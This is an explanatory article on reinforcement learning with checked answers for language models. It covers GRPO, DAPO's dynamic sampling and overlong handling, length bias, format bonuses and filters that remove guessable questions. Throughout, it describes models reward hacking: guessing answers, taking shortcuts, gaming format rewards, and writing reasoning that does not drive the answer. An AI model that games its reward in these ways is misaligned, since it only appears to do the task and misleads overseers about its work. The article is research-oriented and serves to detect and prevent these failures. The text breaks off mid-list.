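# Length bias and format guessing in reinforcement learning for language models, and how DAPO scores overlong responses

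## How a model is trained on checked answers, and where cheap reward comes from

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models now use it heavily in mathematics, programming and other subjects where a computer can check the final answer. This approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3, and the approach's popularity to the Chinese company DeepSeek and its model R1.

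Training on checked answers has two well-known weaknesses. Length bias is any push towards longer or shorter responses for reasons other than quality. Format guessing is when a model earns reward by giving an answer in the accepted form without having solved the problem.

### The training loop

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. A response is one complete output, and in reasoning models most of it is a chain of thought, the working that comes before the final answer. Generation stops when the policy produces an end marker or the response reaches the maximum generation length, a token limit that the training team sets in advance.

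One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The training program draws a question from a collection with known answers.
2. The policy writes several responses to that question. Because the software draws tokens at random, the responses differ. Together they form a group.
3. A verifier, which is a program or a second model, extracts the final answer from each response and checks it. In mathematics it compares the answer with a reference; in programming it runs the code against tests.
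4. The verifier issues a reward, typically 1 for a right answer and 0 or −1 for a wrong one.
5. The training program converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each response scored than its group.
6. An update adjusts the policy. Tokens in responses with a positive advantage become more probable, and tokens in responses with a negative advantage become less so.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run of 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question. The cap on response length was 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 after step 8,200. The reward depended on the final answer and the layout of the response, but not on the quality of the reasoning.

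### From reward to advantage

Why not use the raw reward? A reward of 1 carries little information on a question that the policy nearly always gets right, and a lot on one that it nearly always gets wrong. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, explain the advantage as a comparison between what a choice earned and what the policy earns on average from the same position. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates that average with a second network, the value model, which is usually about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without the value model and takes the average from the group:

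Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, G is the number of responses in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards.

In a group of four responses with one correct, rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead of 0, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.866, but the advantages are the same. (Software that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator gives +1.5 and −0.5, again on both scales.) So with only two possible scores, the choice between 0 and −1 makes no difference. A correct response does get a larger advantage when success is rarer. In a group of 16, a single correct response gets +3.87, while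 each of the other 15 gets −0.26.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. So when a correct response contains a mistaken step or a page of padding, the update reinforces that too.

### Reward hacking and the two shortcuts

The team wants a model that solves problems, but the verifier only checks whether the final answer matches. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the designers meant it to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects it to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper also cites a stricter definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which hacking requires true performance to fall. The looser definition suits this subject better, since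 a model can pick up either shortcut and still improve at mathematics overall.

The term implies no intent on the model's part. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including answers it accepts by mistake. They cite an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic tasks, in which the verifier was rigged to accept wrong answers when the word "python" appeared. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an unrigged verifier.

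An invented example shows how length bias, the first of the two shortcuts, can arise. A question asks how many positive divisors 360 has. The correct answer is 24. One wrong response takes 200 tokens and concludes 18. Another takes 4,000 tokens, starts over several times, repeats itself and concludes 20. Both get the same negative advantage. Suppose the training program averages the loss, the quantity that an update reduces, within each response before it combines the responses. Each token of the long response is then discouraged one-twentieth as strongly as each token of the short one. Over many updates, the policy moves away from short wrong responses faster than from long ones, so its wrong responses grow longer.

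An example of the second shortcut is a response to a four-option geometry question that gives two lines of irrelevant algebra and then puts "C" in the box the verifier checks. C happens to be right, so the response gets the full reward of 1. If all four responses in a group are guesses like this, one will be right on average. When exactly one is right, as in the worked example, it gets +1.73 on every token, including the irrelevant algebra. Whether the verifier has made an error depends on what the team wanted the reward to measure. If the reward should reflect valid reasoning, a right answer reached by flawed steps is a false positive.

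Length bias can come from the reward or from the loss, and fixing one does not fix the other. It comes from the reward when the scorer gives text a higher score for being longer, as a reward model trained on human preferences may, and the team then has to correct the scorer. In the divisor example, the scorer is neutral and the bias comes from the loss, so improving the verifier would not help. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) traced this bias in the loss to GRPO's formula, and found the same division by response length in several popular open-source versions of PPO.

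Longer responses are not necessarily a shortcut to reward, because hard problems can need long reasoning. As DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, which learned from reinforcement learning alone, its responses lengthened steadily while its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the bias in the loss contributed to the lengthening. Useful reasoning and this bias could both have lengthened responses in the same run, and a curve of average length cannot distinguish their effects. Comparing responses to the same question is more informative. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models spent more tokens on harder questions, but that among responses to the same question, the correct ones tended to be shorter. That analysis excluded responses that hit the length limit.

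### DAPO

Much of the later work on length in this kind of training builds on or disputes DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization). Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), mainly from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, released the method in March and presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year. In *DAPO*, they complained that OpenAI and DeepSeek had published too little for others to reproduce their results. A plain GRPO run on Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model, had scored only 30 points on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 47 from the same starting model. DAPO scored 50 with half as many training steps as DeepSeek used, and the team published its code and its 17,000 training questions.

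DAPO makes four changes to GRPO:

- Clip-higher loosens the cap on how far an update can raise a token's probability, from 1.2 to 1.28 times its old value, which gives unlikely tokens more room to grow.
- Dynamic sampling discards questions that the policy answers always rightly or always wrongly, and draws others in their place.
- Token-level loss averages over all the tokens in a group at once, without first averaging inside each response.
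- Overlong reward shaping covers responses near or over the length limit, with one rule that leaves truncated responses out of the loss (overlong filtering) and another that penalises length as the limit approaches (soft overlong punishment).

In the DAPO paper, Yu and colleagues give reward hacking as a reason to use a rule-based verifier instead of a reward model. They propose the four changes to fix other problems they had with plain GRPO, mainly responses that became less varied, noisy rewards and unstable training.

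### Dynamic sampling

The reason for dynamic sampling lies in the advantage formula. If the responses in a group are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group yields no gradient, meaning no direction in which to change the policy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates this effect with 190 mathematics questions that a small model had answered correctly in all 512 attempts or in none. In training on these questions alone, the advantages vanished, and the policy changed mostly because of the KL term, a penalty for drifting from a reference model. DAPO has no KL term, so such groups would contribute nothing.

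Questions whose responses are all right or all wrong still do harm because they take up places in the batch. As the policy improves, more questions get only correct responses, so fewer useful ones remain and each update becomes noisier. DAPO therefore generates 16 responses to each question it draws and keeps only the questions with at least one right and one wrong response. It repeats this until it has a full batch of 512 questions, then updates the policy.

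The team tested its techniques by adding them one at a time. Dynamic sampling came last and raised the AIME score from 42 to 50, the largest single gain. Because the team tried only one order, the eight points measure what dynamic sampling adds to a recipe that already has the other changes, not its effect on plain GRPO.

Resampling requires generating extra responses. Yu and colleagues argue that this adds little time, since a batch has to wait for its slowest responses anyway and training needs fewer steps. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), a project on judging image quality, however, the slowdown was larger. There, 15.75% of GRPO groups had identical rewards. Resampling removed them all and improved the results slightly, but it increased training time per epoch by about 39.5%, and the project went back to GRPO. *MiMo* (2025), on a reasoning model from Xiaomi, reports that resampling becomes less efficient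 as training proceeds, as would be expected if the model gets every response right on more and more questions. Two later systems try to keep the benefit with less generation. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that DAPO drew three times as many questions as each batch needed, and instead draws new ones only until the batch is full. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts a question's difficulty before generating any responses.

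Another, subtler objection to dynamic sampling concerns very hard questions, where nearly all wrong responses fall in groups with no correct response and so carry no penalty. Dynamic sampling discards those groups, so every remaining wrong response shares a group with a correct one and gets a negative advantage. Little changes for correct responses, which were already in mixed groups. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves a version of this asymmetry and concludes that the policy learns more about avoiding the failures it has seen than about repeating its rare successes. The theorem concerns a response's average advantage, though, and the positive and negative advantages within each remaining group still sum to zero.

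DAPO's filter counts the correct answers in a group and ignores differences in reward, which matters when long responses are penalized. Suppose all four responses in a group are wrong and score −1, and one loses a further 0.1 for being long. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation of the rewards magnifies this difference, giving the long response an advantage of −1.73 and each of the shorter ones +0.58. The update would reinforce three wrong responses for being short. DAPO's filter drops this group because it contains no correct answer. A filter that removes only groups with identical rewards, like the one in *Olmo 3*, would keep it, although *Olmo 3* does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages would stay small. *LightningRL* (2026) describes the same problem with a bonus for speed. When every response is wrong, the bonus determines the whole reward, which often leads to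 reward hacking. *LightningRL* also requires at least one correct response per group.

Dynamic sampling does not protect against guessing. If the policy picks at random among four options, a group of 16 responses contains both right and wrong answers about 99% of the time, so the filter keeps the question and the lucky guesses receive positive advantages.

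## Choosing questions whose answers cannot be guessed

Dynamic sampling lets lucky guesses through, so a team has to keep them out earlier, when it chooses the questions.

### When guessing pays

Because the verifier checks only the final answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a full derivation. The update reinforces guessing if guesses succeed more often than the group's average, even if they rarely succeed.

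Suppose a four-option question needs long working, and full attempts that finish are right 80% of the time, but three in four reach the length limit before giving an answer. Full attempts are then right 20% of the time overall, compared with 25% for blind guesses. In a group of 16 responses, eight of each kind, guesses contribute 2 right answers on average and full attempts contribute 1.6. The mean reward is 0.225 and the standard deviation is about 0.42, so the average advantage is +0.06 for a guess and −0.06 for a full attempt.

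That is a small push, but it keeps the same sign as guessing spreads. If a share g of the responses are guesses, the average advantage of a guess is

(1 − g)(0.25 − 0.20) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive for any g below 1, so the policy drifts towards guessing until it hardly makes full attempts at all. The drift reverses only if the attempts improve. If half of them finished instead of a quarter, they would succeed 40% of the time and the update would favour them. Whether a question invites guessing therefore depends on the policy and the length limit as well as on the question.

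Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a similar comparison on small models. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a Python function is correct. The verdict "correct" earns a fixed reward b without being checked, while "buggy" earns r only if the model also gives an input on which the function fails. If the model's counterexamples work with probability p, training should favour real attempts when p × r exceeds b. Across seven conditions with different tasks and models, no run with pr/b above 1 collapsed into the unchecked verdict. Some runs just below 1 also survived, because training improved the attempts before the unchecked verdict replaced them. In the four-option example the ratio is 0.20/0.25, or 0.8, and for one of their models the threshold for collapse lay between 0.80 and 0.95. The comparison is loose because their unchecked verdict is always rewarded,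 whereas a guess is rewarded only sometimes.

The worst questions are the ones that the policy cannot solve but can occasionally guess. If full attempts never succeed, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right beats the group's average. Among eight such guesses, at least one is right 34% of the time, and it gets a large advantage because success is rare in that group. Dynamic sampling keeps the group, and the update can only reinforce guessing.

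### Kimi k1.5's filter

*Kimi k1.5*, the January 2025 technical report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on its model of that name, describes the remedy that later teams cite. The team noticed that some complex problems have simple answers, which a model can reach through wrong reasoning. It excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof-based questions. For the remaining questions, it prompted a model to guess the answer with no chain of thought, and removed any question that the model got right within eight attempts. According to the report, which gives no figure, eight attempts remove most of the easily hacked questions.

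If each of the eight attempts independently has a chance q of being right, the filter removes the question with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁸.

| Chance of a right guess per attempt | Removed within 8 attempts | Attempts needed to remove about 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 8 |
| 10% | 57% | 22 |
| 5% | 34% | 45 |
| 1% | 8% | 229 |

The filter would miss one in ten four-option questions, so it makes sense to exclude them by type as well. The filter is weak further down the table. A 1% chance of guessing correctly matters less, because guessing then beats a full attempt only on questions the model solves less than 1% of the time, and teams usually try to drop questions that hard. But guessing can also get such questions past a difficulty filter. The Kimi team estimated difficulty by having a model answer each question ten times. A question that the model could never solve but could guess 5%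 of the time would show at least one success in 40% of such tests, and would then look hard but solvable.

The filter also removes good questions. A model may get an answer without written reasoning because the answer is guessable or because the question is easy for it, and the test does not distinguish between the two. Losing questions that the model nearly always answers correctly at once matters little, since dynamic sampling would discard most of their groups anyway. It is worse to lose a question that the model gets right 10% of the time without reasoning and 60% with it. Guessing on that question scores far below the average, so training would strengthen reasoning, but the filter removes the question 57% of the time. Comparing the two success rates would save many such questions. A team that already samples full answers to estimate difficulty has both numbers, though eight or ten samples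 give only a rough comparison.

Teams were still using the rule in 2026, sometimes unchanged. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) drops any question that small models answer correctly in one of eight tries without thinking, as well as questions that weak models always solve or strong models never solve. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) excludes proofs and problems whose answers a program cannot put into a stable form for checking. These exclusions, together with filters for quality, duplicates and difficulty, cut roughly 20,000 raw problems to 4,325.

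The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, has a longer list of what makes an answer guessable. Besides yes/no and multiple-choice questions, the Beam team removed:

- questions whose wording hands the reader a short list of candidates
- questions with few possible answers, such as the rank of a matrix
- questions whose answer is unusually common in the whole collection, such as 0, 1 or π
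- questions that need only a memorized definition or formula
- questions that accidentally give the answer away

The team's reason is that when a policy learns to guess inside its chain of thought, the chain of thought stops growing in a useful way and the model degenerates into a "guess-based policy". So a model whose responses stay short during training may still be taking shortcuts.

### Repairing multiple-choice questions instead

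Dropping multiple-choice questions is expensive in fields such as medicine, where exams supply many of the questions with known answers. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, argue for repairing them. They model the chance of a right answer after flawed reasoning as

(1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is the model's tendency to prefer the right option despite flawed reasoning. This tendency is high when the wrong options (the distractors) are easy to dismiss. Making the distractors more plausible shrinks the first term, and adding options shrinks the second.

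Adding answer options and using stronger distractors both reduced how often responses had a right answer but flawed reasoning. A language model judged the responses, and people checked its judgments. Going from two options to ten lowered the rate from 24.1% to 9.5%. Replacing weak distractors with ones that had fooled the model being trained lowered it from 26.0% to 11.0%. With either change, roughly one response in ten would still be rewarded despite flawed reasoning.

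Guo and colleagues trained two models on two-option versions of a general-knowledge benchmark and tested them on the ten-option version. When trained with a randomly chosen distractor, Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.4% and Qwen2-7B scored 46.7%. With the weakest distractor they scored 49.4% and 39.9%, and with the strongest they scored 53.2% and 47.0%. Avoiding weak distractors therefore mattered much more than finding the strongest ones. During training with weak distractors, the models also soon answered many questions right every time, and their responses became shorter.

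They also compared repair with the usual alternative, stripping the options and training on open questions. When the models were trained on medical exam questions, this conversion made almost no difference to Qwen2-7B's average score (40.8%, against 40.9% with the original options) and raised Llama-3.1-8B's by one point (50.5%, against 49.5%). Repairing the distractors instead gave 42.6% and 51.9%. But four of the five test sets were themselves multiple-choice, which favours training in that format. On the fifth, which asks for short answers, Llama did better with the converted questions than with the repaired ones. The comparison is good evidence that options can be worth keeping for a model that will be given multiple-choice questions, but much weaker evidence about open problems.

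*OmniReasoner* (2026), which deals with long videos, turns open questions into four-option ones and discards those that a model can answer with high confidence without seeing the video. Its instructions also require options of nearly equal length, because test-takers often guess by comparing lengths. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) gives tasks with no single right answer a checkable one by asking the policy which of two responses is better, though random guessing still earns the reward half the time.

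### Right answers with wrong or idle reasoning

In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) trained a medical model by fine-tuning Qwen3 32B on worked medical reasoning and then applying GRPO to a randomly chosen tenth of a large medical collection, using only multiple-choice questions. They report that the model could reach the correct letter through completely illogical or factually wrong reasoning, but they give no rate of their own for this. Their test scores could not have revealed the problem, because MedQA and MedMCQA are also multiple-choice and give a lucky guess the same credit as a reasoned answer. Reinforcement learning moved accuracy from 86.9% to 87.1% on MedQA and from 72.3% to 71.9% on MedMCQA.

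*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports how often eleven models solved difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems by using search, guessing or recall at the very step the problem was meant to test. A panel of three language models voted on 3,528 solutions, with no model voting on its own. Subject experts had labelled 300 solutions without knowing the automatic verdict, and the team used 180 of these to tune the panel's instructions and kept 120 for testing. GPT-4.1 relied on such shortcuts most, for 44.1% of the answers it got right, and Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview least, for 8.2%. Shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of all solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to contest problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. They also seemed more common where the answer was an integer or the name of a substance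 than where it was a formula, which fits the Beam team's choice of what to remove.

These percentages depend on judges that agreed with the experts on 75.4% of solutions. The judges missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, which is right for the expert sample, where 35% of solutions were shortcuts. Where shortcuts are rare, false alarms could outnumber misses, although the team had deliberately included many suspicious cases in the sample, which probably inflates the false-alarm rate. Gemini was also one of the three judges. Since no model judged its own work, a Gemini solution counted as a shortcut only if both other judges agreed, which may understate Gemini's shortcut rate.

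Ren and colleagues also define "hacking" broadly, and much of what they measured is further from blind guessing than the word suggests. In one of their examples, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the sixth root, tests nearby numbers, and multiplies until the product matches. They count this as a shortcut because it replaces the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the matching product proves the answer.

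A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The team gave three models added instructions that forbade shortcuts and allowed them to give up. Under the strictest version, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models gave up on 22.5% of problems. Most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts that the models could not replace with derivations.

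Ren and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning taught the models to take these shortcuts, but they do not claim causality. They argue that a reward for the final answer is the same whether the model derived the answer or searched for it, and that guessing scores better than giving up. Training models with and without such a reward would test this, but they leave that to future work. Their comparison of model versions does not settle the question. Newer GPT and Gemini models took fewer shortcuts than older ones, and so did Claude Opus up to version 4.7, but version 4.8 took more.

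Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, did run the training. They asked whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer at all, and used two measures:

- Causal importance of reasoning. The researchers cut the chain of thought after each token, make the model answer at once, and compare the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full chain. They average the difference over all the cuts. A value near 0 means that the model had settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning.
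- Sufficiency of reasoning. A second model, GPT-4o mini, reads the reasoning with the answer deleted, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the second model reaches the same answer both times.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle-like tasks, rewarding only the final answer. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell in 19 tasks, and its sufficiency fell in 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 in 18 tasks. The researchers then trained the same model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, it did about as well as the version trained with reasoning, with final accuracy differing by 0.05 on average. On tasks where either measure was high, the version trained with reasoning finished 0.18 higher in accuracy.

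The model had learned to compute answers without using the text it wrote, which is a different failure from guessing them by luck. Many of the tasks, such as rotating a matrix, have answers that can't be guessed, so a filter for guessable answers would not help much. Two other changes helped. On eight tasks where the written reasoning had little effect on the answer, fine-tuning on 64 worked examples before reinforcement learning raised causal importance from about 0.05 to 0.4 by the end of training. Adding either measure to the reward also raised it, without lowering accuracy. The main results come from a 3-billion-parameter model that had never been trained as a reasoning model, and a larger model on harder problems may need its written steps more.

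An outcome reward can also stop providing a training signal. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model explain why a software access rule allowed or blocked a request, a task where a program can compute the true reasons exactly. A verifier that checked only the words "allow" or "block" ranked the less faithful of two explanations higher 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. Nearly every response soon had the right word, so 137 of 150 training steps carried no signal. Faithfulness fell slightly under this reward, from 0.731 to 0.714, while runs that used the exact reasons as the reward reached 0.838 and 0.905.

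### The case that outcome rewards improve reasoning

Against all this stands a simple argument. Sound reasoning usually leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does, so rewarding right answers should favour sound reasoning on average, even if some flawed responses get through. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, make this precise. Let α be the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning, β the chance after unsound reasoning, and p the share of responses with sound reasoning. In a large group, GRPO gives sound reasoning an average advantage of

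(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

and unsound reasoning −p(α − β) / σ. This is the formula for the four-option example with different labels. As long as α exceeds β, each update makes sound reasoning more likely. Wen and colleagues concede that the condition can fail, when a model has a bias that happens to give the right answer, and that training may then reinforce the bias.

The theorem's guarantee does not cover a good derivation cut off by the length limit, because a chain of thought counts as correct only if it is both accurate and complete. In the four-option example, the few full attempts that finish have a positive advantage. But all full attempts begin in much the same way, so their opening tokens receive the average advantage of the finished and truncated attempts, which is negative. The update can therefore favour complete derivations over incomplete ones and still make the policy less likely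 to start a derivation.

Earlier work had found that a base model catches up with its trained version if given enough tries, and had concluded that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's successes after many tries were luck. They compared the published DAPO model with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and counted a try as successful only if the reasoning was sound as well as the answer. A smaller reasoning model judged the solutions, reading each one several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of tries up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and it had none on a third benchmark with many physics questions.

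They also repeated DAPO's training and tracked the reasoning throughout. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the earliest steps, but slowly. After 180 steps, the policy answered nearly all of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial fraction of its responses to them still contained flawed reasoning. Once every answer in a group is right, the outcome reward can no longer correct these flaws.

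This is the best evidence that rewarding final answers improves reasoning, but the conditions were favourable because DAPO's training questions all have integer answers, which are hard to guess. Gazal-R1's questions each had only a few options. The gap between α and β explains why the two results are compatible. When a question has a huge range of possible answers, flawed reasoning rarely succeeds and β is close to zero. With four options, β is at least about a quarter unless the distractors mislead, and α has to be well above β to give the policy a clear signal. Choosing questions whose answers are hard to guess helps keep β low.

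### Checks a team can run

The check that takes the least compute is to compare, for each question, the policy's accuracy when it answers immediately with its accuracy when it reasons first. Questions on which the immediate answers are at least as accurate are the ones to remove or rewrite. The check is worth repeating during training, because both accuracies change as the policy and the length limit change. For questions about an image or a video, the equivalent check is to hide it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues used a version that takes more compute, in which a second copy of the policy is trained to answer directly. If that copy is as accurate as the one that reasons, the reasoning is not contributing to accuracy.

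To see whether the answer follows from the reasoning, a team can cut off the chain of thought at intervals and check when the answer stops changing. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues used ten cuts instead of one per token when they needed to save computation. A judge model can also read the reasoning of responses that scored as correct. Wen and colleagues allow for the judge's mistakes by asking it several times and reporting both a strict and a lenient count. Looking for wrong steps is not enough, because a shortcut such as a numerical search can be free of errors. When Ren and colleagues tried an ordinary step checker on correct answers, only about 42% of the solutions it flagged were shortcuts, and it passed 14.7% of the shortcuts.

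Another test for multiple-choice questions is to ask them again without the options. Suppose a model scores 70% on four-option questions. If it guessed blindly whenever it did not know, it would know the answer to 60% of them, and guessing on the other 40% would add 10 points. If it then scores only 45% on the open versions, blind guessing cannot explain the remaining 15 points, and the model is probably recognizing or eliminating options. Some questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", make no sense without their options and have to be left out of the comparison or rewritten. Guo and colleagues warn that rewriting can change a question's meaning, so someone should check that the old answer still fits.

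## Scoring the answer's format without paying for it alone

The verifier has to find the answer in each response before checking it, and a response may run to thousands of tokens and mention dozens of numbers. Teams therefore prompt the policy to put its final answer in a set place, usually inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a frame around it. A program called an answer extractor reads only that place. The policy has to learn both to solve the problem and to put the answer in the right place, and the second is much easier to learn.

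### How extraction goes wrong

An extractor can miss a correct answer. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. One model ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while another put B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that reads only boxes credited only the second. A verifier that compares answers character by character also rejects a correct answer written in a different form, such as 0.5 when the reference is 1/2.

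Loosening the extractor can cause the opposite error. Some extractors take a letter from the text when they find no boxed answer, so they could credit a response that ran out of tokens while the model was still considering option B.

Both errors mislead the update, but the policy can learn to avoid a strict extractor's mistakes by boxing its answers. An unboxed answer earns no reward even when it is right, so rewarding correct answers already teaches the format, as long as the policy sometimes boxes a right answer. A separate reward for format is optional, and it has side effects.

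### Integer answers in DAPO

The DAPO team took its questions from the web and from competition sites, where the answers include expressions, formulas and plain numbers. According to *DAPO*, it is hard to write rules that parse all of these reliably. The team therefore had a language model rewrite questions where needed so that every answer is an integer, as in the AIME competition. If the original answer has the form (a + √b)/c, the answer to the new question is a + b + c. The resulting dataset, DAPO-Math-17K, has 17,000 questions.

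Suppose the original answer is (3 + √5)/2. A correct response might give it as 1.5 + √5/2 or (6 + √20)/4, and the verifier would need algebra to confirm that they are equal. The answer to the rewritten problem is 3 + 5 + 2 = 10, which a simple comparison can check.

Rewriting the questions can introduce new errors. Taking a, b and c from (6 + √20)/4 gives a sum of 30 instead of 10, so the new question has to specify which form to use. A wrong expression, such as (2 + √6)/2, can also give the correct sum of 10. A small whole number is also easier to guess than an expression with a square root, so a team that filters out guessable questions should do so after the rewriting.

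DAPO pays nothing for format as such. A right answer scores +1, and everything else scores −1.

### What a small bonus does to the advantages

If a model often leaves its answer unboxed, a team might add a small bonus for using the box, say 0.2 on top of the 1 for a right answer. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards can magnify even a bonus this small, just as it magnifies a small length penalty.

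In a group of four wrong responses, two of which use the box, the rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.1, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A group with two right answers and two wrong ones, scored 1 and 0, gets the same advantages. Training therefore pushes the policy as strongly towards boxing a wrong answer as it would towards solving the problem. A smaller bonus, such as 0.01, would give the same advantages.

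Dynamic sampling drops this group because it has no right answer, but the bonus can also distort groups that pass the filter. Suppose that of 16 responses, one boxes the right answer, five box a wrong one and ten have no box. The mean reward is 0.1375. The five wrong boxed responses each score 0.2, above the mean, so each gets an advantage of about +0.22.

The distortion fades as the policy learns the format. Once every response has a boxed answer, all of them get the bonus, and subtracting the mean reward cancels it. The distortion lasts longest on questions where some ways of responding produce a boxed answer much more reliably than others.

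### Which rules pay for a guess

Guessing at once is the most reliable way to reach the box. A long derivation may hit the length limit first.

A gated reward counts format only if the answer is right. For example, it might give 1.2 for a right answer in the box, 1 for a right answer elsewhere, and 0 for any wrong answer. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a rule that gives −2 if there is no boxed answer, −1 if the boxed answer is wrong, and +1 if it is right.

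Consider an invented question on which a blind guess is right 1% of the time. Full attempts box the right answer 10% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time, and otherwise run out of tokens before boxing anything. The average rewards are:

| Rule | Immediate guess | Full attempt | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, 0 otherwise | 0.01 | 0.10 | attempt |
| +1 if right, −1 otherwise (DAPO) | −0.98 | −0.80 | attempt |
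| 1 if right, plus 0.2 for any box | 0.21 | 0.18 | guess |
| Gated: 1.2 if right and boxed, 0 if wrong | 0.012 | 0.12 | attempt |
| −2 no box, −1 wrong, +1 right | −0.98 | −1.40 | guess |

The last rule rewards a box more, relative to correctness, than the 0.2 bonus does, even though it punishes wrong answers and punishes missing ones more. Adding 2 to every score leaves the advantages unchanged and makes the scores 0 for a missing answer, 1 for a wrong one and 3 for a right one. The rule therefore gives one point for a box and two more for being right, so a box is worth half as much as correctness, compared with a fifth as much under the 0.2 bonus. In this example, guessing produces a box 60 percentage points more often and a right answer 9 percentage points less often, so it scores higher on average whenever a box is worth more than 0.15 times as much as correctness.

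If full attempts nearly always finished, neither rule would favour guessing. The rules that reward only correct answers still don't address questions that a model can get right by guessing.

Li and colleagues capped responses at 8,192 tokens and switched off DAPO's dynamic sampling, so groups in which every answer was wrong stayed in their training. When only some responses in such a group had boxed answers, training favoured those responses. It is unknown whether this encouraged guessing, because all their runs used the same reward.

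Gating has drawbacks too. It needs an extractor that reads answers outside the box. If the extractor reads only boxed answers, the gated reward is just the ordinary reward for correct answers on a different scale. In a group where every answer is right but only two of four use the box, dividing by the standard deviation again magnifies the difference, and two sound solutions get an advantage of −1. DAPO's filter would drop that group. A model that never gets a boxed answer right also can't learn the format from a gated reward, so it has to learn it some other way.

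*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a handbook based on runs with one or a few GPUs, recommends starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns the format by imitating worked examples. The next step is partial credit if the reward stays at zero, followed by gating on correctness if the policy starts to exploit a reward with several parts. The handbook also describes a failed run in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

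### Why hard questions are the most exposed

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, derive how a format reward acts on the chain of thought. They write α for the reward of a right answer, β for a wrong answer in the right format, and γ for anything else. The update then has two parts:

- a push towards reasoning that ends in a right answer, with weight (α − β) × P(right)
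- a push towards reasoning that ends in a well-formed answer, with weight (β − γ) × P(format)

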